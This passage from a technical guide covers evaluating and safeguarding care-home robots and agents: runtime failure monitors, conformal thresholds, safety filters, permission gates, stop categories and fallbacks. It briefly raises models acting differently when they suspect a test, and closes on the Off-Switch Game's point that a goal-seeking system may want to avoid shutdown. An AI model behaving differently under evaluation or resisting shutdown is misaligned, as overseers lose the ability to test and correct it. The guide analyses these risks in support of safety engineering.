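The same question arises for robots that run on general-purpose models. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether their models suspected a test, so it is unclear whether suspicion contributed to the greater caution around real people in RoboRisk. Differences between a real hand and a simulated one could also give a model good reason to be more careful. For a VLA model that produces only movements, evaluators have no written reasoning to examine. They could compare its behaviour in a test room with recordings of similar scenes from ordinary work, although it might behave differently only because the test room looks unfamiliar.

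### Deciding what the results permit

Evaluation results usually support some uses of a robot in a building and leave others untested, so they seldom justify approving or rejecting it for the whole building. The evaluators can instead write the operational design domain (ODD) to match the evidence. In the care home, the robot might collect laundry from corridors during the day, because it has passed many varied trials there and staff are nearby. It might clear a meal tray only after a nurse confirms that she has checked it. Occupied bedrooms at night would stay outside the ODD, because the evaluators have too few trials there and a mistake could lead to a broken hip.

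They also have to decide which components each permission relies on. Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near, but Google DeepMind describes its models' stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system." If a permission is safe only when the model detects people, the care home needs another way to prevent collisions before granting it.

Early use can supply the missing trials, as long as a failure would do little harm and somebody is watching. The evaluators should decide beforehand which results would extend the robot's permissions and which would withdraw them, because a care home that has already paid for a robot can easily explain away poor results. They should also count near misses, such as a frame that a nurse took back from the gripper. Otherwise the record will look clean only because staff stepped in, and the care home may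 conclude that they no longer need to watch the robot.

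## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and coming failures

Tests before use cover only the conditions that someone thought to test. A runtime monitor can watch a robot at work and warn when conditions look unfamiliar or when an attempt seems about to fail. Neither warning can replace the other, because although robots fail more often in unfamiliar conditions, many attempts there succeed and many attempts in familiar conditions fail.

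### Unfamiliar scenes and failed attempts

Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, measured how often unfamiliar conditions and failure occur together. They used a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on ten simulated LIBERO tasks, and collected 500 familiar starting scenes and 1,400 altered ones, 200 for each of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, such as a moved camera or a reworded instruction. The robot succeeded in 751 of the altered scenes and failed in 649. It failed 27.5% of the time when the layout changed and 77.5% of the time when the camera moved. Every kind of change produced both successes and failures on every task.

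Before the robot moves, the first stage of VLA-Scope uses the opening image and the instruction to classify the scene as familiar or unfamiliar. It flagged about 6% of the familiar scenes and 1,184 of the 1,400 altered ones as unfamiliar. The robot succeeded in 580 of the flagged altered scenes, so a flag did not reliably predict failure. The robot also failed in 45 of the 216 altered scenes that the first stage missed.

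A familiar scene does not ensure success either. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five longer LIBERO tasks with unaltered images, and it failed in 43 of 100 attempts.

Monitors that detect only novelty can be useless in a new place. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which two simulated robots tried to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes and succeeded 41% of the time. Three novelty detectors compared the scenes with those from earlier successful runs, and all three raised an alarm in every successful attempt. In a care home where nearly every room is new to the robot, such a detector would raise alarms all day, even when the robot was doing its job correctly.

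A novelty check is still useful because it can run before anything has gone wrong, such as while the robot waits in a bedroom doorway. VLA-Scope's check runs only once, so it would not detect somebody switching off the light a minute later. It was also trained on examples of the same seven kinds of change that it was tested on, so it might do worse on other kinds.

Neither judgement helps with the walking frame. If the robot gets it into the cupboard, these monitors count the attempt as a success.

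### What a monitor can read

Most failure monitors keep a running score for each attempt and warn when it rises above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

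The second stage of VLA-Scope predicts more accurately as an attempt goes on, but later predictions leave less time to act. It combines the kind of change with measures of the robot's movements, such as how sharply one command differs from the next, and a summary of the policy's internal state. In attempts of up to 220 actions, its AUROC was 0.69 after 10 actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60.

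Monitors compute their scores from several kinds of signal, one of which is the consistency of the policy's planned actions. Many policies plan a chunk of actions and plan again before they finish it, so consecutive chunks overlap in time. Agia's method, STAC, samples many possible chunks at each planning step, measures how much the old and new sets differ where they overlap, and adds up these differences over the attempt. A robot that plans to pass a chair on the left, then on the right, then on the left again will soon have a high total.

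Sampling takes time, which is a problem for large models. *SAFE* (2025) reports that generating ten samples instead of one took 1.5 times as long with π0 and 2.2 times as long with a related model, π0-FAST. A policy can also be consistently wrong. In simulated tasks where the robots mostly failed by stalling or steadily doing the wrong thing, STAC caught only 44% of failures.

A policy's internal computations can also signal that it is failing. To turn an image into a movement, its network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. *SAFE* shows that when the policy π0-FAST is failing, its activations tend to fall in the same region, a "failure zone", even across different tasks. In one attempt, they entered this zone when the robot dropped a pot.

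The monitor in *SAFE* is a small network that learns to recognise this pattern from successful and failed attempts. The simpler of its two versions scores each step from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores, while the other keeps a memory of earlier steps. On tasks absent from the monitor's training data, their AUROCs averaged 0.78 and 0.77 across four simulated test settings, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Each check took less than a millisecond because the policy computes the activations anyway.

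Collecting failures for training can be expensive or dangerous, so Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, used only successes. They labelled each step of a successful attempt with the fraction of time remaining:

ζₜ = 1 − t/T

Here t is the current step and T is the length of the attempt. They then fitted a linear formula that estimates ζ from the policy's activations. During use, the monitor compares this estimate with the fraction that would remain if the attempt were of average length. For example, if successful attempts take 200 steps on average, the fraction remaining at step 100 should be 0.5. If the estimate is 0.8, the robot is behind by 0.3, and the monitor warns if this gap exceeds the threshold.

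This design has a drawback in a care home, because a robot that properly waits for a resident to cross the corridor will also fall behind schedule.

A monitor can also use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to watch a video of the attempt. Agia gave GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, a description of the task, the video so far and the time limit, and asked whether the robot was failing. In the box task, GPT-4o classified every successful attempt as a failure when given only a single image, but correctly recognized 91% of them as successes when given video. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow for a falling cup but may be fast enough for a robot that is stuck. In a second task, covering an object, Agia used a Claude model instead. Across both tasks, the video check and STAC together caught 93% of the failures in which robots stalled or did the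 wrong thing, compared with 44% for STAC alone.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared all these signals on 600 simulated attempts by π0.5, half of them failures. For the last column, they trained the monitors on three of six tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera image | 0.87 | 0.66 |
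| Consistency between successive plans (STAC) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Spread of sampled actions | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Activations, trained on successes and failures | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress, estimated from activations | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Video, general-purpose progress model | 0.78 | Not tested |
| Video, same model after fine-tuning | 0.92 | Not tested |

The novelty monitor did well on known tasks but much worse on unseen ones, presumably because every attempt at a new task looks novel. The two monitors in the table that read activations did almost as well on unseen tasks as on known ones. Another monitor, which looked for novelty in the activations, fell from 0.90 to 0.63, so reading activations is not enough by itself. The two good results are encouraging for a robot that moves, although the tasks all came from one simulator and the policy had been trained on them.

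STAC did poorly here, but it can work in other settings. In *SAFE*'s tests on unseen tasks, a version with ten samples scored 0.85 with π0-FAST and 0.48 with π0. Whether planned actions become erratic before a failure seems to depend on the policy, so an integrator who replaces the policy should test the monitor again.

The video model, Robometer, took about 550 milliseconds per check, while the progress monitor took 0.03 milliseconds. But speed may not be the deciding factor. A model that accepts instructions could in principle be given the instruction that walking frames belong beside the bed, and might then flag it when the robot takes one away, though none of these studies tested this.

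On a real robot arm, the progress monitor had the best average AUROC, 0.78, for telling failing moments from normal ones. But it scored only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, meaning it usually gave successful moments higher failure scores than failing ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans barely change the camera image, and that the robot's movements look normal while it spills them. When they left this task out of the monitor's training data, the score rose to 0.84. Each task had only 20 attempts, so results for single tasks are unreliable.

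### Warning before the failure happens

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still warn too late to prevent a failure. If its score jumps whenever a cup breaks, it separates failed attempts from successful ones perfectly, but the warning comes after the cup has broken. With its threshold set to give 5% false alarms, the progress monitor had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the simulated attempts, 19% by the halfway point, and 64% by the end.

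*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a monitor meant to warn earlier. Like the monitor in *SAFE*, it reads activations, but it learns only from the part of each failed attempt before the failure began. The researchers reasoned that later steps would teach a monitor to recognize attempts that have already failed rather than ones about to fail. To find when each failure began, they had a Gemini model examine video of the attempt, at about one cent per failed attempt. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or a wrong object, which could help in choosing a response.

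The monitors were scored out of 100, counting only warnings given at or before the moment of failure. When the test tasks required a skill missing from the training data, VLA-TuG scored 39 and the version of *SAFE*'s monitor with a memory scored 30. When the tasks were new but the skills familiar, both scored 40. On a real robot facing an unseen task, they scored 26 and 25, respectively. These low scores suggest that giving timely warnings in a new setting remains much harder than the AUROC figures imply.

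Mahato and Ren set an even narrower target, the last 15 steps before a failure. Their monitor was a simple formula fitted to the activations in one layer of OpenVLA. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the success rate from 57% to 17%, and tested the monitor on the failed attempts. Its AUROC was 0.972, close to the maximum of 1, but its AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, was only 0.352.

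Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the share of target steps that the monitor catches. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so a value of 0.352 means that, on average, only about a third of the flagged steps were among the last 15. The AUROC does not reflect this low precision because it does not depend on how rare those steps are.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 steps come shortly before a failure. A monitor that flags 90% of those 200 and 5% of the rest separates the two groups well, but it flags 180 steps correctly and 490 wrongly, so its precision is 27%. Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the share of steps that come shortly before a failure, here 0.02. An AUPRC of 0.352 is strong by comparison, but it may not be good enough for someone who has to respond to each warning.

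When Mahato and Ren set a warning threshold, the monitor gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt on unaltered images. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA often failed on these images too. The researchers present the study as evidence that the activations contain a warning signal, and do not regard the monitor as ready for use. The fitting and test attempts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, which probably inflated the AUROC of 0.972. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, without refitting the formula, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

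### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Someone has to decide how high a score must be before the monitor warns. Conformal prediction is a way to set this threshold with a guaranteed error rate, if new cases resemble the calibration cases. In its simplest form, an engineer records n successful attempts and notes the highest score in each. The engineer also chooses α, the acceptable share of successful attempts with a false alarm. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n peak scores, where

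k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose the tidying robot has collected laundry successfully nine times, with these peak scores (all illustrative):

0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.20, 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.52

If the care home accepts false alarms in 20% of successful attempts, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.38. The peak score of a tenth successful attempt under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It exceeds 0.38 only if it takes the ninth or tenth place, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 10. This argument works for any monitor and any pattern of scores.

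Using the peak score matters because a monitor that checks at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. VLA-Scope used a fixed threshold that was not based on peak scores. At the 60th action, its score was above the threshold in 12.5% of the attempts that later succeeded, but in 51% of them it had crossed the threshold at least once by then.

Stricter limits need more data. With nine attempts and α = 0.01, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores. A 1% limit needs at least 99 successful attempts. In their real-robot tests, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes per calibration, so they could not set a limit much below 7%.

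The guarantee covers false alarms only. A monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it but miss most failures. The guarantee also holds only on average across calibrations, so a particular set of calibration attempts may give a threshold that is too low. In VLA-TuG's simulated tests on familiar tasks, this method with a 20% false-alarm limit gave 19% false alarms on average but stayed within the limit in only 57% of calibrations.

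### What a move does to the guarantee

The ranking argument assumes that the new attempt could have been any of the ten. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the attempts would not change their probabilities. A move to a new building breaks the assumption. If the nine laundry attempts took place in private homes, all scores may be higher in the care home's dim corridors, even when the attempt succeeds. The threshold would still be 0.38, but perhaps half of the successful attempts would exceed it.

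Some monitors use a threshold that changes during the attempt. *SAFE* sets its threshold with functional conformal prediction, which takes the average score of successful attempts at each moment and adds a margin. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that a change of conditions can make the robot faster or slower, so that step 50 of a new attempt no longer corresponds to step 50 of the old ones. It uses a constant threshold instead, but its guarantee still covers only successful attempts under familiar conditions.

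Podolinsky and colleagues measured how well such limits hold on unseen tasks. They also tried a stricter method, Learn-then-Test, which looks for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, both keeps the false-alarm rate within a set maximum and catches at least a set share of failures in time. If no threshold passes, the method returns none. They repeated the procedure 14 times, holding out different tasks each time. The table shows average results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. The averages in the last column include only the calibrations that produced a threshold.

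| | Simple conformal | Functional conformal | Learn-then-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrations that gave a threshold | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| False alarms, familiar tasks | 19% | 18% | 10% |
| False alarms, unseen tasks | 37% | 31% | 16% |
| Failures caught in time, unseen tasks | 62% | 47% | 37% |
| False-alarm limit held on unseen tasks | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 5 of 7 |

Podolinsky and colleagues report that VLA-TuG's limits held on unseen tasks in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% is six of the seven calibrations that produced a threshold at a 15% limit, and it covers only false alarms. The 21% matches the simple conformal method at limits of 15% and above, but the functional method reached 29%. Several calibrations also shared the same unseen tasks, so all these percentages are rough.

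The stricter method is clearly better at keeping to its limit, mainly because it leaves a margin. Its false alarms also rose by about half on unseen tasks, but they started from 10% rather than 19%. However, it catches fewer failures. At the 20% limit, it guaranteed catching only 35% of failures in time, and on unseen tasks it met that guarantee in four of seven cases. Its refusals may be the most useful feature for a care home, since the integrator can learn from them before the robot starts work that the monitor can't meet the requirements.

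Another approach is to make the calibration attempts more like the new setting. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added attempts with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate *SAFE*'s monitor. On a real robot in altered conditions, the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST.

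To put these gains in perspective, a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77 on the same attempts. The method also depends on someone guessing what will change. An integrator can easily add dim light and wheelchairs to the calibration data, but may not think of a resident who follows the robot and holds its arm. The surest remedy is to recalibrate with successful attempts from the care home itself, and again after any change to the robot, its policy or its work.

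### How often a warning is right

When failures are rare, most of a monitor's warnings can be false even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose 2% of attempts fail, and a monitor catches 90% of failures but also gives a false alarm in 10% of successful attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it would warn about 18 of the 20 failures and 98 of the 980 successes, so only 18 of its 116 warnings, about 16%, would be right.

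If 20% of attempts fail, the same monitor warns about 180 of 200 failures and 80 of 800 successes. About 69% of its warnings are then right, although nothing about the monitor has changed. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

share of warnings that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor catches, and f is the share of successful attempts that trigger a false alarm. The rule also applies to monitors for software agents.

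A warning that is right 16% of the time can still be useful. Failure is about eight times as likely after a warning as it is overall, and when the monitor gives no warning, the chance of failure falls from 2% to about 0.2%. Whether that is good enough depends on what a warning triggers. Five unnecessary one-second pauses by a robot do little harm, but a nurse who has walked upstairs for five false alarms may ignore the next one.

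The formula also helps interpret published results. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that if false alarms are limited to 20% and at least 35% of failures are caught, about 71% or more of warnings should be right. This holds for their data, where more than half of the attempts failed. For a robot that fails 2% of the time, the same two limits guarantee only that about 3% or more of warnings are right.

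A move can change all three quantities in the formula. The robot will probably fail more often at first, which makes each warning more likely to be right. But the false-alarm rate may also rise, and it nearly doubled for the simple conformal method on unseen tasks. If 20% of attempts fail and the false-alarm rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the share of warnings that are correct falls from 69% to 53%. The monitor may also catch fewer failures. The care home can measure these rates by running the monitor silently for a few weeks while trained staff watch the robot and record which attempts fail.

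## Limits and stops outside the learned model

A warning from a monitor has no effect unless some component can act on it. Engineers often give this job to a simple component outside the learned policy, which can override the policy's commands or stop the machine. An engineer can thoroughly test a one-line rule such as "brake if anything is closer than the stopping distance", but nobody can check how a vision-language-action (VLA) model with billions of parameters will behave in every room. If the rule has final control of the motors and the sensor readings are correct, it works however badly the policy behaves.

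### A simple controller that can take over

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the normal work but is not guaranteed to be safe. A much simpler safe controller handles situations that could become dangerous. A monitor decides which controller is in charge. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and later applied it to flight control and spacecraft.

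In the tidying robot, the VLA policy would be the high-performance controller, and the safe controller might only brake the wheels and hold the arms still. The monitor has to switch early enough for the brakes to work. If the robot moves at speed v, takes time τ to react and slows down at rate a, then

stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2a)

For illustration, suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 0.45 m to stop, but only about 0.16 m at half that speed. A monitor that always switches to braking at 0.3 m would therefore be too late at the higher speed.

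*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Simplex limits the learned policy's authority, so that the policy acts only while the conditions for safe operation hold. Simplex does not make the policy easier to verify. The limit is useful after a move to a new setting because an integrator can fine-tune or replace the policy without redesigning the safe controller. The integrator still has to recheck figures such as the stopping distance, which a heavier gripper or a freshly mopped floor lengthens.

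The backup also has to differ from the component it backs up. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicating a learned component gives little protection against faults in its design, so engineers combine different algorithms or sensors. If the robot's monitor and policy share one camera, neither can detect a resident hidden behind a laundry trolley.

### Fixed limits on speed and force

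A simpler safeguard is a fixed cap on speed or force, which the motor controller enforces whatever the policy commands. Limiting speed is effective because the energy a robot brings to a collision rises with the square of its speed (½mv², where m is mass and v is speed). A 60-kilogram robot (again illustrative) carries 30 joules at 1 m/s and 7.5 joules at 0.5 m/s.

These caps work better in a new setting than most safeguards because they don't depend on the scene, but the right values may change. A nudge that a healthy adult would hardly notice can knock over a frail resident, so the care home needs lower caps than a private house. But if the integrator sets the grip limit too low, the robot will drop full laundry bags. A fixed speed cap also works poorly in a large building, since a speed that is safe beside a bed is needlessly slow in an empty corridor.

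### Limits that tighten with distance

A control barrier function makes the limit depend on the situation. It is a formula, h, that is positive when the robot is safe and reaches zero at the boundary of what the engineers allow. If the robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from people and d is its distance from the nearest person in metres, then h = d − 0.5. The robot must always satisfy

ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h is changing and α is a rate constant chosen by the engineer. The margin may shrink, but the less of it is left, the more slowly it has to shrink. If the person is standing still and the robot approaches at speed v, then ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes

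v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With α set to 1 per second, the permitted speed in m/s is the distance in metres minus 0.5. The robot may approach at 1.5 m/s from 2 m away, at 1 m/s from 1.5 m and at 0.2 m/s from 0.7 m. At 0.5 m it must stop. A robot that always moves at the permitted speed covers about 63% of the remaining distance to this boundary each second, so it keeps approaching the boundary without crossing it. A larger α allows faster approaches and later braking, which may be more than the real brakes can handle.

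A safety filter applies this condition to every command. It looks for the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ + αh ≥ 0

Here u is the command sent to the motors. At 1.5 m, the filter would leave a command of 0.8 m/s unchanged and reduce a command of 1.2 m/s to 1 m/s. The calculation is quick enough to repeat many times a second.

If a resident walks towards the robot at 0.8 m/s, the permitted speed falls by 0.8 m/s. At a distance of 1.1 m it is then −0.2 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If there is a wall behind the robot, no command satisfies the limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore lists a fallback for this case among a filter's requirements, along with up-to-date estimates of where everything is.

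### When the distance is wrong

Suppose the robot measures a distance of 1.5 m when the true distance is 1.1 m. The filter calculates correctly from each reading, so it permits 1 m/s when the limit should be 0.6 m/s. If the error stays at 0.4 m, the robot will keep approaching until it measures 0.5 m, when it is 0.1 m from the person.

Engineers can allow for such errors by subtracting the largest expected error from each distance reading. With an allowance of 0.4 m, a reading of 1.5 m permits only 0.6 m/s, which is safe in this case. When the reading is accurate, though, the robot stops 0.9 m away, so it can't hand anyone a towel and may not get past a wheelchair.

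Choosing the size of the allowance is also hard. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) explores estimating the worst error from how densely the training data cover a situation. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) notes that the resulting guarantee depends on the error staying within a fixed bound. A bound measured in bright living rooms may be too small for a dim corridor.

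*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter to the VLA model π0.5. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model identifies the most important obstacle, a detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure it. The software then encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids (stretched spheres), and the filter keeps the two apart. In 1,600 simulated attempts at cluttered tasks, the filter raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. When the hand could move but not rotate, the share rose from 18.7% to 77.9%.

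Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never hit the obstacle if the software identifies and measures it correctly. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception failures, such as choosing the wrong object or underestimating its size. The filter guards only the hand, so the forearm can still knock things over.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the filter to the wrist and forearm and had it track moving objects. Across six simulated conditions, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, with any movement of the hazard by more than a millimetre counted as a collision. A real robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

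One of Agarwal's experiments suggests that better perception would solve only part of the problem. When the hazard moved 30 cm, the collision rate was 46% without the filter and 22.4% with it. Giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and position lowered the rate only to 18.4%. The remaining collisions may have come from parts of the arm that the filter did not guard, or from its approximate model of how the arm moves. In 6 of 624 attempts, the system named the hazard wrongly and guarded a different object, a failure that the average rates don't show.

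Agarwal's filter has another weakness that a buyer should ask about. When it finds no safe command, it records the problem but still sends the policy's original command to the motors, which leaves the robot unprotected.

### What a filter costs and what it leaves out

A filter can keep a robot safe but also prevent it from finishing its task. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer, with an obstacle across the direct path in both tasks. Without a filter, π0.5 hit the obstacle in every run but still finished the two tasks 30% and 45% of the time. With a filter, it never hit the obstacle but finished each task only once in 20 runs.

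Errors compound here too, because the filter pushes the arm off the path the demonstrators took. Hu and colleagues noticed the same effect. In their tests, though, the filter raised task success overall, because without it the robot often knocked over objects that then got in its way.

Huang and colleagues fixed much of this by changing the training data. They kept the number of demonstrations the same but had people take curved paths or swing to the left or right, with no obstacle present. The filtered robot then completed the two tasks in 65% and 75% of runs. When the demonstrations showed people going around actual obstacles, it completed them in 75% and 90%. The robot still needed the filter after retraining. Without the filter, the retrained policies avoided collisions in the sponge task in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones. An integrator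 who adds a filter should retest the whole robot with the filter switched on, and may need to record some demonstrations that include detours.

Even a perfect safety filter would not stop the robot from putting the walking frame in the cupboard, because the robot can do so without breaking any limit on speed or distance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that a safety filter has no model of the task and uses only the robot's current state. That state does not include whether somebody will need the frame during the night.

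Staff could forbid contact with the frame, and a vision-language model could find it in the camera image. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) works towards such limits, which depend on context as well as distance. But a strict ban would also stop the robot from bringing the frame to a resident who asks for it. Someone still has to decide which contacts are acceptable, and the filter can then enforce that decision.

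### Permissions, gates and reversible steps

For a software agent, the equivalent of a force cap is a permission, which limits the files, accounts and tools it can use. Suppose the care home has an agent that orders supplies. It can read the stock list and fill a shopping basket, but its account can't make payments, even if the agent concludes that the home needs more gloves.

An action gate checks each proposed action before it takes effect. For example, a gate could pass orders below €200 and hold larger ones for the manager. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies the idea to agents that propose changes to a company's cloud systems, and compares its gate to Simplex. The gate can reliably enforce the approval procedure, but its assessment of whether a change is sensible is probabilistic. Safety filters have the same limitation, because it is easier to check that an action is allowed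 than that it is right.

Developers can also make more of the agent's steps reversible. The agent can archive files instead of deleting them and hold emails for ten minutes before sending. People then need to approve only the few steps that nobody can undo, which leaves them more time to consider each one.

A gate works only if the agent has no other way to act. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proves that every request in its design passes two checks before it reaches the machine. The proof assumes a single channel between the agent and the machine. That assumption no longer holds if someone at the care home gives the ordering agent a manager's login to save time.

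### Testing gates on a simulated robot

Qin and colleagues built their gates for robots, where an agent chooses from a list of skills such as grasping or navigating. Each skill comes with a description of the permissions it needs, its risks and how to reverse it. The first check decides whether the agent may use the skill. The second can allow the request, refuse it, refer it to a person or modify it, for example by lowering the speed. A monitor then watches the action, and a recovery component can retry it, return the robot to a safe position or hand over to a person.

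The researchers compared this framework with five alternatives, running each in 1,000 simulated trials with a robot arm on a mobile base. Two of the alternatives imitate AutoRT and RoboGuard, published systems that check a plan only before it starts.

| Method | Blocked unauthorised actions | Detected violations during action | Continued unsafely | Recovered from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
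| Fixed rules beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full framework | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The three best methods blocked the same share of unauthorised actions. The full framework did better only once the robot was moving, when the others had little or no way to detect a problem. It also blocked no legitimate requests, though Qin and colleagues warn that real rules have less clear boundaries than their simulated ones.

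The 61.3% detection rate is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work on a real robot, because the researchers preset the simulated monitor's chance of noticing each violation. That chance varied between four types of environment and averaged 60%. When they raised it to its maximum, detection rose to 96.4%. They had kept it low in some environments to avoid false alarms.

The framework's lowest detection rate was 24.8%, for cases in which a person came too close, because it checked for people only in the environment type meant for spaces shared with them. The four types were equally common, so one would expect roughly this rate if it detected nearly everyone in that type and nobody in the others. A care home robot left on the settings for an empty test building would also fail to detect people who came too close, even with every component working as designed.

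Returning to a safe position worked in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some actions cannot be reversed. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked human approval, but the approvals were random signals, so the test did not show whether a real nurse would approve the right requests.

These gates suit robots whose work is divided into named skills. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a VLA model turning images directly into movements makes no skill requests for a gate to check. A care home could use both kinds of limit, with a gate on jobs such as "enter room 14" and a filter on the movements within each job.

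The robot halts if the framework itself crashes, whereas Agarwal's filter lets the policy continue when the filter finds no safe command. Qin and colleagues point out that halting can also cause failures when timing matters, though it seems the more cautious choice.

### Three ways to stop a machine

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop. They differ in what happens to the power.

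| Category | Power to the motors | Tidying robot holding a hot mug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | The arm may sag or drop the mug |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The robot slows smoothly, but the arm may sag afterwards |
| 2 | Stays on after the stop | The arm holds the mug level, but a fault could still move it |

Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts, so it is the most reliable way to remove power. Category 2 keeps a load steady but relies on the motors and their controllers. The standard allows only Categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because the machine should end up without power. For a robot holding a hot mug, the integrator might fit brakes that lock the arm when the power goes off.

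A humanoid uses its motors constantly to balance, so if they lose power while it is standing, it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. Agility Robotics gave its humanoid Digit a Category 1 stop for this reason. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit also has a separate safety controller, so its safety functions don't depend on the software that plans its work.

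### Fallback states

A stop is one example of a fallback state, the condition a system enters when it cannot safely continue. Engineers of automated vehicles call this a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. A car that loses a sensor on a motorway could stop in its lane, pull onto the hard shoulder or take the next exit. Each option is usually safer than the one before, but needs more of the car to be working. In some vehicles a driver has to take over to reach the minimal risk condition, while more automated vehicles have to reach it themselves.

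A drone that switches off its motors in flight falls. It can hover instead, but only until its battery runs down, so it needs somewhere to land. A care-home robot carrying soup could freeze beside a resident, who might reach for the bowl. If the robot's camera and arm still work, it would be safer for it to put the soup on a clear table before stopping. Stopping a software agent can also cause problems. If someone stops one halfway through moving 500 residents' records, some records may be in neither the old system nor the new one. Databases avoid this by treating a group of changes as one transaction, which either completes or leaves everything as it was.

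Designers can therefore prepare several fallbacks in order of preference, each needing fewer working parts than the last. The soup-carrying robot might first try to reach a table, then stand still with the bowl level and sound an alarm, and use the brakes alone only if everything else has failed. The right fallbacks depend on the building. Moving to the side of the corridor is a good fallback in a warehouse with wide aisles, but in a care home it may put the robot in front of the handrail.

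*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Agility's latest humanoid, Digit 5, watches for people and responds by moving out of the way, standing still or dropping to its knees. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of gravity and greatly reduces its need to balance, so it is less likely to fall on anyone. Agility has shown this in a promotional video, which is not evidence of how reliably it works. In a narrow corridor, a kneeling robot could also block a wheelchair or trip a resident with poor eyesight.

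### Whether a machine would allow itself to be switched off

A system that plans towards a goal may have a reason to avoid being stopped, since it usually can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when such a system would do better to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot considering an action can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans and let them decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

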